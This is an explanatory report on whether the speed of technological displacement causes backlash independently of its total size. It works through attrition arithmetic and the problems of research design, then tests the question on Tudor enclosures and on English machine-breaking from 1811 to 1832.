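# Does the speed of technological change provoke backlash apart from its size?

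## How speed and size differ, and why they are hard to separate

New technology has repeatedly put people out of work, and some of them have fought back. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. In recent decades, many voters in declining factory districts of Europe and the United States have moved towards parties that reject the existing political order. Economists, historians and political scientists disagree about what turns job loss into such resistance. Some think people can absorb a great deal of change if it comes slowly enough, so speed does damage of its own. Others think resistance depends on how much people lose in the end, however long that takes. Still others point to circumstances, such as whether there is other work nearby or whom the losers blame.

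If speed provokes resistance, a government that welcomes a technology can still avoid some of the conflict by slowing it down, though the benefits will take longer to arrive. If the total loss provokes resistance, slowing the change only postpones the conflict, and the money would do more good as compensation or investment in new industries. Artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing, because public opposition to it has grown before any large loss of jobs.

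### The terms

The *size* of a change is the number or share of jobs or livelihoods it has eliminated by the time it is complete. Its *speed* is the share of those lost per year. A trade that goes from 100,000 jobs to 40,000 has gone through a change of the same size whether it took five years or fifty. For AI, speed can refer to the capability of the systems, their adoption by firms or the loss of jobs, and each moves at its own rate. Capability can advance well ahead of the other two. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a review of research on technology and political behaviour, note that law, cost and other barriers may keep firms from ever automating work that machines could technically do.

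The *adjustment rate* is how fast the people affected can retire, move, retrain or find other work. One part of it is *natural attrition*, in which a workforce shrinks because employers do not replace people who retire or leave voluntarily. Adjustment seems to be slow. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) estimated that American workers leave routine jobs hit by automation at 2.7% a year and jobs hit by Chinese imports at 1.8% a year, and that the rate was about 3% for Colombian industries that lost their tariff protection in 1990. At 2.7% a year, half of the original workers would still be in the disrupted jobs 26 years later. Lehr and Restrepo chose the rates that made their model reproduce the wage and income losses other researchers had measured, rather than counting people who moved.

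*Backlash* is organised or electoral resistance to a change, and it takes three forms. *Unrest* covers riots, machine-breaking, political strikes and mass protest. *Radicalization* is a shift of votes or attitudes towards extreme or anti-system parties. *Policy reversal* is when a government withdraws or blocks something it had allowed or promoted. Each can occur without the others, and the people who lose most from a change are not always the ones who resist it. Gallego and Kurer describe a study by Kurer that followed the same people over time in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It found that routine workers who were exposed to automation but held on to their jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populists, while those who became unemployed tended to stop voting. Layoff counts may therefore be a poor guide to radicalization.

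### A worked example

Suppose an occupation of 100,000 people hires nobody, loses 4% of its staff a year to natural attrition, and must shrink to 40,000 at a constant yearly rate. How many people do employers have to dismiss?

If the change takes 20 years, the yearly rate *r* must satisfy 100,000 × (1 − *r*)^20 = 40,000, which gives *r* = 4.48%. Attrition covers 4 percentage points of that and layoffs the remaining 0.48. In the first year, 4,000 people leave on their own and employers lay off 478. Both numbers then shrink in proportion to the workforce, so layoffs make up 10.7% (0.48/4.48) of the losses every year, or about 6,400 of the 60,000 jobs lost over the 20 years.

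If the change takes 5 years, *r* rises to 16.74%. Attrition still covers only 4 points of that, so employers dismiss 12,745 people in the first year. Over the 5 years, they lay off about 45,700 people, or 76% (12.74/16.74) of all job losses.

| Years taken | Jobs lost per year | People who leave by themselves | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 14,300 | 45,700 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 27,400 | 32,600 |
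| 20 | 4.5% | 53,600 | 6,400 |

A change four times as fast forces seven times as many people out of their jobs, because attrition can remove only so many jobs each year, and a faster change leaves fewer years for it. If the change took longer than about 22 and a half years, employers would not need to dismiss anyone.

The 4% attrition rate is an assumption, and the result for the 20-year case depends heavily on it. Wolf and Lockard (2018), in *Occupational separations*, reported US projections for 2016–26 in which 4.7% of workers leave the labour force each year and another 6.4% move to a different kind of occupation. At 4.7% attrition, the 20-year case has no layoffs instead of 6,400, while the 5-year case still has about 43,200. Including workers who change occupation raises attrition to 11.0% a year, after rounding, and reduces layoffs in the 5-year case to 20,600. That rate overstates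 voluntary departures, since some people change occupation because they have lost their job.

The chance that a worker leaves an occupation also varies widely with age. In 2019, Andrew O'Bar of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated the odds for an example worker, a woman with a bachelor's degree in a healthcare occupation. Her yearly chance of leaving the labour force or changing occupation was 8.2% in her early twenties, 2.9% in her early fifties and 6.6% in her early sixties. An occupation can therefore shrink faster without many dismissals if most of its workers are near retirement than if most are around fifty.

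The example also leaves out things that happen in real declining trades. Employers usually keep hiring a little, so they have to dismiss more people to reach the same reduction. Dismissals also fall when workers see the trade declining and quit sooner; Wolf and Lockard concede that their assumption of equal leaving rates in growing and shrinking occupations may not be entirely valid. Employers can also cut pay instead of staff. Lehr and Restrepo cite a finding that by 2007 Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind similar workers in pay, a loss that layoff figures would not include. Young people lose opportunities too, because the 53,600 jobs that disappear without a dismissal in the 20-year case will never be open to school-leavers. Gallego and Kurer suspect that the children of workers in such jobs may feel the consequences strongly, even where their parents never lived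 through a shock.

### Why comparing regions does not settle it

Most statistical studies of backlash compare places over one fixed period. A researcher might record the share of jobs each region lost from 2000 to 2010, then check whether the radical vote rose more where the loss was greater. Over those ten years, a region that lost 10% of its jobs averaged losses of 1% a year, and a region that lost 5% averaged half a percent. Because the period is the same for every region, the average speed of the loss is always exactly proportional to its size.

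A little algebra makes the problem plain. Suppose that the rise in the radical vote, *V*, depends on the size of the loss, *S*, with strength *a*, and on its speed, *S*/*T*, with strength *b*, where *T* is the length of the period in years:

*V* = *aS* + *b*(*S*/*T*) = (*a* + *b*/*T*) × *S*

A regression of votes on job losses over *T* years yields a single coefficient, *a* + *b*/*T*, where *a* is the effect of size and *b* the effect of speed. If the coefficient is 0.3 over ten years, each point of job loss adds 0.3 points to the radical vote, but this could reflect size alone (*a* = 0.3, *b* = 0), speed alone (*a* = 0, *b* = 3), or a mixture of the two. Data on a period of a different length would help separate them, whereas data on more regions over the same ten years would not. If only size matters, the coefficient is 0.3 over both five and twenty years; if only speed matters, it is 0.6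 over five years and 0.15 over twenty. This comparison works only if nothing else about the two periods differs, which is a strong assumption.

Researchers usually measure *exposure* instead of counting lost jobs, because a region may lose jobs for reasons that also affect how it votes. Exposure is how strongly a change affects a place or worker, and it is usually computed from the local mix of industries before the change began. If imports grow over a decade by 30% of national demand for furniture and 60% of national demand for toys, a town with 10% of its workers in furniture and 5% in toys has an exposure of 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 60 = 6. A town with 2% in furniture and 1% in toys has an exposure of 1.2. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines national changes (the shifts) with local employment shares.

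A link between import exposure and regional outcomes does not prove that imports caused those outcomes, since imports may have risen partly because American factories were already failing. Researchers can estimate cause and effect without an experiment by using an *instrumental variable*, a factor that shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through it. The standard example, which *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) works through, is research by David Autor and colleagues on Chinese competition in the United States. Autor's team used the growth of Chinese exports to other countries, which depends little on conditions in any American town, to predict each American region's exposure. They then related regional outcomes only to the predicted part of exposure. The data cannot fully prove that an instrument affects the outcome only through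 the supposed cause, so researchers have to argue for it. Borusyak and colleagues describe two ways to do so. Researchers can show that the shocks fell on many industries more or less at random, or that places with different industries would have followed parallel paths without the shock.

Many studies of voting do neither carefully. Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, found that only about half of the articles published since 2021 cite either line of defence, and that many of these state the assumption without arguing for it. When he reanalysed Colantone and Stanig's well-known study of Chinese imports and European elections using what he regards as the correct procedure, its results lost statistical significance. Park died before he finished the manuscript. The loss of significance makes the effect less certain but does not show that there was none.

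Even a perfect instrument cannot separate speed from size, because it removes other causes of the vote but does not change the length of the period being measured. Repeated shocks to the same places add a related problem. *Shift-Share Instruments and the Impact of Immigration*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, presents evidence that when the same places receive immigrants decade after decade, the usual estimates mix the response to the latest arrivals with the continuing response to earlier ones. Job losses also tend to recur in the same towns, so a jump in the radical vote after a bad decade may be a reaction to the pace of losses in that decade or to everything the town has lost since its first factory closed.

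### Three rival accounts

On the *pace* account, whose best-known statement comes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, a change of a given size causes more backlash the faster it happens. The attrition example gives one reason. Another is crowding, which happens when shrinking sectors shed workers faster than growing ones can take them on. Gavin (1993) analysed the resulting unemployment in *Unemployment and the Economics of Gradualist Policy Reform*.

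*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the largest yearly flow of displaced workers equals the share of tasks eventually automated, times the speed of adoption, divided by four. Doubling the speed doubles that peak but leaves the total unchanged. Retraining programmes have limited capacity, so the queue for them grows, pay falls in the jobs that people are retraining for, and some workers permanently stop looking for work. In one calibration, the workforce outside routine jobs ends up eight percentage points smaller under fast adoption than under slow adoption, although the same tasks are automated in both. The direction of this result follows from the assumption that longer queues drive people out of the labour force. The model also has no voters, so it doesn't show whether the hardship leads to backlash.

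Economists also disagree about whether slower change would leave people better off overall. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) find that the best speed of automation is considerably lower than an untaxed market produces, because slower automation raises consumption early on, when displaced workers value it most. Lehr and Restrepo find that gradual shocks do less harm in the short run and recommend temporary taxes on automation and imports, but they estimate no gain from slower technological progress itself in either of their American cases.

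Gallego and Kurer suggest that sudden shocks are easier to notice and so easier for politicians to exploit, which may be one reason why automation, a gradual process, has featured less in campaigns than trade or immigration. If the pace account is right, backlash should peak when yearly losses peak and ease when they slow, even though the total is still rising. Generous early retirement should also reduce backlash, since it raises the adjustment rate. However, Gallego and Kurer report a comparative study by Gingrich, which found that workers highly exposed to automation were no less likely to vote for populists in countries with more generous early retirement. This counts against the pace account but does not refute it, because countries do not choose such policies at random.

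On the size account, backlash depends on the total and lasting loss. Gallego and Kurer lean this way when they judge that technology need not cause a large backlash, and that the outcome depends on the magnitude of the effects and the number of direct losers, so far a fairly small group. On this view, a 20-year decline should produce about as much resistance as a 5-year one, though perhaps later and spread over more elections. Resistance should continue after the layoffs end if the jobs never come back, and a sudden shock should have little lasting effect if work soon returns. Speed and size are harder to separate in Levy Yeyati's model, where fast adoption removes the same number of jobs as slow adoption but leaves more people permanently out of work. Speed could therefore produce backlash through lasting loss, and evidence that radical votes follow permanent exit from the labour force would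 fit both accounts.

The third account explains the reaction by *local conditions*, meaning what other jobs are within reach, how geographically concentrated the losses are, how well organised the people who lose out are, and whom they hold responsible. Studies in Gallego and Kurer's review found that robots reduced employment and wages in exposed American areas, while in Germany new service jobs fully made up for the lost manufacturing ones. The same review reports that workers at risk of automation tend to turn against trade and immigration and seldom against technology. If this account is right, places with equal losses over equal periods should react very differently, and organisation should shape the form of the reaction, with strikes where unions are strong and protest votes or abstention where they are weak. The losses may then radicalise many people without any reversal of policy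 on the technology that caused them.

### Designs that could tell them apart

The most direct test compares two regions or occupations that shrank by the same share, one over five years and the other over twenty. But slow declines are rarely accidental. Governments use subsidies to slow a decline where they fear trouble, and strong unions bargain for gradual closure, so slow declines tend to happen in places where workers are organised. If a slow decline provokes little backlash, the reason may be the concessions a union won rather than the slower pace.

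Comparing fast and slow phases in one place avoids part of this problem, because the town, its industries and its politics stay roughly the same. If protest rises when closures speed up and falls when they slow, that supports the view that pace matters. But losses accumulate from one phase to the next, and by the later phase the people most likely to protest may have retired or moved away.

Researchers can also randomise information about timing. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which some Americans read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. Because the dates are assigned at random, nothing else differs systematically between the groups. However, the experiment varies only what people expect about speed, and it measures survey answers rather than behaviour such as rioting or voting.

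Gallego and Kurer judge that economy-wide technology shocks as sharp as the surge of Chinese imports are rare or nonexistent. They suggest case studies that trace a shock through one occupation or industry instead. Each study covers a single case, and the cases differ in many ways, but a historian can often establish how many jobs disappeared and in which years, which gives both the size and the speed of the shock.

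## Tudor enclosures and Polanyi's argument for slowing change

In chapter 3 of *The Great Transformation* (1944), a history of how market economies rose and collapsed, Polanyi bases his argument for slowing economic change on a dispute over English farmland. Between the 1490s and the 1640s, landlords and richer tenants, often wanting to graze sheep, fenced off land that whole villages had used, and the Crown tried to stop them.

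### Who lost by enclosure

In much of England a farmer's land lay in strips scattered over large open fields, usually three. After the harvest, the village's animals grazed the stubble. Villagers also had common rights to use meadows and woodland, cut gorse and turf for fuel, and dig clay and stone for building, according to Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*. *Enclosure* ended these rights and put the land under one person's control, usually behind a hedge or fence.

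Polanyi points out that where enclosed fields stayed under the plough, employment held up and the harvest grew. Most of the hardship came from turning ploughland into sheep pasture, because a flock needs far fewer workers than a grain crop. According to *The Enclosure Movements in Tudor-Stuart England* (2012), a University of Toronto lecture, this became attractive from the 1460s because England's population had fallen, which made farm labour expensive, and because a boom in cloth exports to Antwerp raised the demand for wool. Thomas More complained in *Utopia* (1516) that sheep had begun to eat men. The University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons* reproduces the passage.

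Cottagers, who made up perhaps 30% of the peasantry in the Midlands, lost first. They worked part-time for wages, farmed a few strips and kept animals on the common. Copyholders, the largest group of tenants, held land under a written entry in the manor court's roll. Many could pass it on only for a set number of lives, so a lord could eventually take it back. Freeholders and prosperous tenants mostly gained, and many enclosed land themselves.

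Some of the people who lost out could find other work. Spinning and weaving were spreading through the countryside, partly on wool from the new pastures, and London grew from about 60,000 people in 1500 to 450,000 in 1650. But more and more people wanted that work as England's population rose, by the Toronto lecture's figures, from 2.3 million in the 1520s to 5.6 million around 1650. A family evicted in the 1470s, when many holdings stood empty, probably had a far better chance of finding another holding than a family evicted in 1600.

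### What the Crown did

Parliament began to legislate in 1489, with an act that required anyone letting out a farm of more than 20 acres to keep up the buildings needed for tillage. According to Tudor Times' *The English Wool Trade*, the act had little effect. A proclamation of 1514 went further and ordered landowners to plough again all land that had been arable at the start of Henry VII's reign. More acts followed in 1515 and 1516, and in 1517 a royal commission began recording enclosures. In June 1548 the Duke of Somerset, who governed for the boy king Edward VI, ordered a new inquiry under his friend John Hales. According to Tudor Times' *Edward Seymour*, Hales shared Somerset's moral objections to enclosure.

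Somerset fell from power in 1549. Polanyi writes that his enemies then wiped the enclosure laws from the statute book, but Parliament was legislating on tillage again by 1563 and passed two further acts in 1597. The fullest account of the next period is a 1967 chapter by the historian W. E. Tate, which Gosling reprints in *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s*. Tate dates an active policy against enclosure from 1607. In 1624 Parliament repealed all the old acts except the two from 1597, yet in 1630 the government ordered the removal of recent enclosures. It appointed commissions in 1632, 1635 and 1636, and fined some 600 people between 1635 and 1638. The Civil War of the 1640s ended the policy.

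### Polanyi's argument

Most historians before Polanyi thought the Tudor efforts against enclosure had been wasted. H. de B. Gibbins, writing in 1895, called the laws "utterly vain". James Gairdner took their frequent repetition as proof that they did not work, and the economist Eli Heckscher attributed such policies to a poor grasp of economics.

Polanyi accepts most of their facts. He concedes that the laws never stopped enclosure or even seriously obstructed it. Hales admitted that he could not collect evidence because enclosers had their own servants sworn onto the juries. A lord could sometimes escape a penalty by driving a single furrow across his new pasture.

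Polanyi rejects the conclusion that the laws achieved nothing because they failed to stop enclosure. A measure that does not stop a trend may still delay it, and the delay may have been its purpose. He argues that governments often cannot choose where an economy is heading but can affect how fast it gets there, and that "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". The rate matters because people who lose their land need time to find another living. Whether they find one before hardship ruins them depends on how fast the change displaces them compared with how fast they can adjust.

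Suppose, using invented numbers, that enclosure in one county will eventually displace 10,000 families, and other work can take in 600 families a year. If landlords evict 1,000 families a year, they finish in ten years and leave 4,000 families without a living. If they evict 500 a year, enclosure takes twenty years and every family finds work as it is evicted. The 4,000 would eventually find work too, if the new jobs kept coming, but Polanyi thinks people can suffer fatal damage while they wait.

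Polanyi rejects the argument that everyone gains from enclosure in the long run, because it assumes a working market economy, which Tudor England did not have. Such an economy would have moved people, food and money to where they were needed. Until someone shows that new livelihoods appeared, he would count the immediate harm as the final harm. He concludes that England survived enclosure without grave damage only because the Tudors and early Stuarts slowed it to a bearable pace and relieved its victims.

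The point about delay is sound, but it shows only that the laws could have worked, and Polanyi's conclusion depends on their having worked by a wide margin. He does not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without them, and his claim that they prevented ruin is hard to reconcile with his concession that they did not seriously obstruct anything.

### Did the laws slow enclosure?

There is little direct evidence that the Tudor laws slowed enclosure. Writing in a student journal, Li (2018) examined the proclamations and statutes of 1489 to 1549 and judged them ineffective, noting that enclosure riots had broken out by the 1530s. Enforcement ran into basic problems. The 1489 act depended on what counted as a farmhouse, and lawmakers were still trying to define a house more than a century later.

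Tate says that the fines of the 1630s let offenders carry on, which suggests that they worked as a price for enclosing land. A price can still slow enclosure by putting off landowners who expect only a small profit, though nobody knows how many the fines put off. Lehr and Restrepo recommend a temporary tax on automation on the same principle.

The best available test of Polanyi's argument is whether enclosure sped up after the Crown's policy against it ended in the 1640s, as it should have if the policy had been holding it back. Gonner (1912), in *Common Land and Inclosure*, found instead that enclosure continued steadily through the seventeenth century. This is evidence against Polanyi, but it isn't decisive because the surviving records of private enclosure are poor.

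Other things also slowed enclosure, including a slump in the cloth trade. According to the Toronto lecture, the export boom ended when the government revalued the currency in 1552, and a new boom from the 1580s until 1618 came with a new round of enclosure for pasture. A lull in enclosure in the middle of the sixteenth century may therefore have been due more to trade than to Parliament.

The need for agreement could also slow enclosure. Heldring and colleagues explain that before the eighteenth century, a whole parish could enclose only if every landowner consented. Many owners still enclosed piece by piece. Under the later parliamentary procedure, the owners of about three-quarters of the land by value could overrule the rest. The older rule probably slowed enclosure in parishes with many small owners, but it did nothing for cottagers, who had no vote, and was no obstacle where one lord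 owned everything.

### Did revolt come when enclosure was fastest?

In 1983 the historian J. R. Wordie published the standard estimates of how much land was enclosed and when, which Turner (1986) summarises in *Parliamentary Enclosures*. The yearly rates below are simple averages of Wordie's totals.

| Period | Share of England enclosed | Percentage points per year | Major risings |
|---|---|---|---|
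| Before 1500 | 45% | – | – |
| 1500–1599 | 2% | 0.02 | Kett's Rebellion, 1549 |
| 1600–1699 | 24% | 0.24 | Midland Revolt, 1607 |
| 1700–1799 | 13% | 0.13 | – |
| 1800–1914 | 11.4% | 0.10 | – |

Turner doubts the largest of these numbers. Wordie's direct estimates covered only about three-quarters of the country, and he assigned the missing quarter to the seventeenth century because that was the period with the fewest records. Turner thinks it odd that so much enclosure drew so little comment at the time, and suspects that private enclosure was spread over the whole five centuries.

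Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, treat land owned by charities as a sample of all land and reach a very different result. They estimate that only 27% of England was common in 1600, little more than Parliament later enclosed. Their more tentative figure for 1500 is a third. On these figures, common land shrank by about six percentage points of England's area in the sixteenth century and very little in the seventeenth, whereas Wordie puts the larger loss in the seventeenth. They also find that most common land in 1600 was closed to people without formal rights. The waste that the landless poor could use made up only 4% of the country.

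Under either chronology, the fastest enclosure came much later. Turner reports that Parliament enclosed 18% of England in two periods of about twenty years each, the first in the 1760s and 1770s and the second during the wars with France that ended in 1815. That is about 0.45 percentage points a year, more than twenty times Wordie's rate for the century of Kett's Rebellion. Neither period of enclosure led to a rising on Kett's scale, although Turner notes mounting evidence of opposition, and enclosure later added to the grievances behind the riots of 1830.

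Kett's Rebellion began on 8 July 1549, when people at Wymondham in Norfolk tore down landowners' fences. Robert Kett, one of those landowners, joined the rebels and became their leader. About 16,000 people camped outside Norwich, and royal troops killed at least 3,000 of them before the rebellion ended in late August. Norfolk was an odd place for a revolt if the speed or size of enclosure was the cause. According to the Toronto lecture, enclosure did the most damage in the Midlands and was less disruptive in East Anglia, which includes Norfolk. Hales's inquiry had covered seven central counties but not Norfolk.

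The Midland Revolt fits the geography better. McDonagh and Rodda (2018), in *Landscape, memory and protest in the midlands rising of 1607*, describe more than a month of unrest in Northamptonshire, Leicestershire and Warwickshire, much of it over the conversion of common ploughland to sheep pasture. In early June about a thousand men and women dug up hedges at Newton in Northamptonshire. The hedges were new, as Hindle notes in *Imagining Insurrection in Seventeenth-Century England*, and belonged to a local landlord, Thomas Tresham. Forty to fifty rioters died in the fighting, and the authorities executed others afterwards.

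Recent enclosure was clearly the immediate target at Newton, and the late sixteenth century had brought a new round of conversion to pasture. But the same three counties had been losing ploughland for generations. In the returns of the 1517 commission, only 11% of the enclosures in Warwickshire and Leicestershire, and 13.5% of those in Northamptonshire, were for arable farming, compared with 61% in Berkshire. Much land was also still open, and Northamptonshire later had one of the highest shares of land enclosed by Parliament (Partida 2014, *Drawing the Lines*). The people of 1607 could have been reacting to recent enclosures, to a century of losses or to the prospect of more, and estimates by century are too coarse to distinguish these explanations.

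Hard times may matter more than the pace of enclosure. By 1607 population growth had made land and work scarcer, so the same number of evictions would have hurt more. That would fit Polanyi's comparison of the rate of change with the rate of adjustment, since people can adjust more slowly even if change does not speed up. But hardship alone was not enough to cause a revolt. In November 1596, amid failed harvests and falling wages, a few poor men in Oxfordshire planned to march on London and hoped for two or three hundred recruits, but none came and the authorities soon arrested the planners.

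These figures measure land, not how many families lost their living. An acre enclosed by agreement and kept under the plough counts the same as an acre cleared for sheep. Enclosure in the seventeenth century could therefore have covered land quickly, as Wordie estimates, and still have displaced fewer people than in the sixteenth.

### Less harm or less revolt?

In Chapter 3, Polanyi argues that slower change does less harm to the people it displaces, which is different from claiming that it provokes less revolt. He judges whether change is too fast by asking whether the dispossessed can find a new livelihood before lasting damage sets in. He never says that slower enclosure would have prevented Kett's Rebellion, which appears in the chapter as an episode in the struggle between the Crown and the landlords.

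Polanyi's theory of backlash comes later in the book and does not depend mainly on speed. Mayhew, in *Markets to Market to Protection*, describes it as a "double movement" in which governments extended markets to land, labour and money, and society then moved to protect itself. Landowners, bankers and merchants sought protection along with workers. Polanyi thought the system itself provoked this reaction, because people could not live for long in a society run entirely by markets.

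The economist Joseph Stiglitz comes closer to the political claim in his foreword to the 2001 edition. He argues that rapid change destroys old safety nets before new ones exist, and he blames the speed of Russia's market reforms for breaking down social relations. He also writes that Indonesia suffered political turmoil after the International Monetary Fund ended food subsidies while wages were plummeting. But the losses in both countries were large as well as sudden. Russia's economy shrank by almost half, and we can't tell from its experience what the same loss would have done if spread over twenty years.

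The Tudor record gives the political claim little support. Both revolts fell within the century and a half when, on Polanyi's account, the Crown was keeping enclosure at a bearable pace. There might have been more revolts without the laws, but the laws may also have encouraged people to act. Polanyi accepts there was some truth in the charge that Somerset had emboldened the rebels of 1549 by denouncing enclosure. In 1607 the Midland rioters followed John Reynolds, a tinker known as Captain Pouch, who claimed to have the King's authority to destroy enclosures.

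## Machine-breaking in England, 1811–1832

The machines that English workers attacked between 1811 and 1832 spread at very different speeds. Rough figures exist for these machines, whereas nobody counted the families that enclosure displaced. Textile workers who called themselves Luddites broke knitting frames and cloth-finishing machines from 1811. Cotton weavers who worked hand looms at home lost their trade to the power loom over several decades. Farm labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines during the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830, which economists have studied parish by parish.

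### The Luddites

The Luddites took their name from a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, and began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Framework knitters there made stockings on hand-operated frames, a type of machine more than two centuries old. They objected to some employers using the frames to knit wide sheets of cloth, which were cut into cheap stockings, and hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, conclude that the Nottingham men cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation.

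The knitters' trade was not shrinking either. By contemporary counts, Britain had about 30,000 knitting frames in 1812 and more than 48,000 in 1844. The Luddites destroyed about 1,000 frames in roughly a year. Mokyr and colleagues also write that factories wiped out the frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. Steam-powered knitting became common only around the middle of the century.

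The Yorkshire croppers did face replacement. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanized the raising, and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, quotes figures for the trade. Between 1806 and 1817, the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. By 1817, 1,170 of the 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

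If every cropper had a job in 1806, the trade lost 35% of them in 11 years, or about 3.8% a year. The natural attrition of 4% a year in the worked example at the start of this report would have covered that loss without any dismissals. The real figure was probably higher, because the count leaves out men who had already given up the trade. But 1817 was a year of deep depression, and some of the men out of work might have lost their jobs even without the machines.

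The croppers first petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws, including a Tudor ban on gig mills, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In April 1812 about 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill, where the owner used shearing frames, and the defenders mortally wounded two of them. Later that month other croppers murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Mokyr and colleagues describe the croppers as well organised and clearly determined to slow mechanisation, but think that in Lancashire machines were mostly a convenient target in disputes between employers and workers.

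All three counties were suffering from the wartime collapse of overseas trade and from high bread prices. The government made frame-breaking a capital crime and sent as many as 12,000 troops. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Trade had started to recover by then, so it is hard to tell whether repression or returning work did more to end the attacks.

### The hand-loom weavers

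Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but few manufacturers found one worth using before the 1810s. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820, 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850. The usual estimates of the number of cotton hand-loom weavers, which go back to G. H. Wood's 1910 history of wages in the industry, are about 240,000 in both 1820 and 1830, 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850. By these estimates, the trade lost 82% of its workers between 1830 and 1850, shrinking by 6.5% a year in the 1830s and 10% a year in the 1840s.

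By that measure the weavers' decline was fast, and Mokyr and colleagues describe it as largely over within one generation. It seems slow because the weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. A weaver who earned more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 earned 8 or 9 by 1820 and about 6 by 1830. Most of this fall came while power looms were still very few. Weaving was easy to learn, and discharged soldiers, Irish migrants and country people crowded into it as wages dropped.

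The weavers protested throughout this decline, mostly by petitions and strikes for a legal minimum wage, which Parliament refused. They attacked power looms in two bad years. In April 1812 a crowd burned a mill at Westhoughton in Lancashire. In April 1826, after a banking crisis had put much of the industry out of work, crowds destroyed about 1,000 power looms in east Lancashire within a few days, and soldiers shot and killed at least six people.

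The worst loom-breaking came when the number of weavers was near its peak. Nothing on the same scale happened in the 1830s and 1840s, when their jobs were disappearing fastest. Many weavers instead joined the Chartists, a mass movement for giving every man the vote. Chartism was strongest between 1839 and 1842, which fits the view that rapid job losses provoke resistance, but those were also years of severe depression. Mokyr and colleagues point out that weavers' children also had other options, such as working in the mills or training as engineers and telegraph operators.

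### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm labourers threshed the crop by hand through the winter, beating it with wooden flails to separate the grain from the husk. This work supplied up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, so they spread slowly until about 1810, when prices fell and the machines improved. A horse-powered thresher raised output per worker about fivefold.

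No one recorded how many labourers lost threshing work. The group at risk was the roughly 745,000 adult male farm labourers counted in England by the 1831 census. A partial estimate is possible from the 1834 inquiry into poor relief, in which 574 parishes gave usable unemployment figures for both summer and winter. Unemployment in these parishes was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017), a working paper later revised, finds that this gap was 2.1 points wider where threshing machines had spread, with no difference in summer unemployment. That increase is small beside the paper's claim that mechanical threshing largely eliminated labourers' winter earnings, although the unemployment figures leave out people who kept some work at lower pay.

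The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across southern and eastern England. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded higher wages, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents took place in 45 counties, most of them before April 1831. In the last five months of 1830 rioters attacked 514 threshing machines, so only about one incident in six involved an attack on one. Mokyr and colleagues think the riots were as much about cheap Irish labour as about machines, and that historians have greatly exaggerated workers' fear of being replaced.

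### Counting machines and riots

In *Rage against the Machines*, the published version of the same research, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether parishes with threshing machines had more riots. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They counted a machine if an advertisement offered a farm that had one, or if a manufacturer named a customer who owned one. They also added machines from county farming surveys. They found about 600 machines in 9,674 parishes, and about 95% of parishes had none on record.

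Between 1830 and 1832, 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine had at least one riot, compared with 13.6% of parishes without one. Among parishes similar in population density, the share of farm workers, the ratio of men to women, and distance from the village where the riots started, Caprettini and Voth found that each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

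That estimate is uncertain for three reasons. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Something else about a parish could have encouraged both machines and riots. The records also miss most of the machines, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes but newspapers had advertised them in only 36 of those parishes.

To get around these problems, Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with heavy soil were therefore less likely to have threshing machines, for reasons unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy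 soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034), or 6.6 with controls for region.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is almost certainly too high to apply to every machine. At that rate, 600 machines would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. Poor records partly explain why the estimate is so high. If newspapers and surveys recorded only about one machine in nine, as the attacked parishes suggest, the effect of a single machine is about 0.7 riots. The implied total would still be more than 3,800, because there would also be nine times as many machines.

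Voth and Caprettini's working paper offers another explanation. The estimate applies to parishes that bought machines because their soil suited wheat, and these parishes employed many people in summer who had little work in winter. This is plausible, but it also points to a weakness in the method. Wheat parishes may have had more desperate labourers each winter even without machines, so light soil could also have led to riots through winter unemployment.

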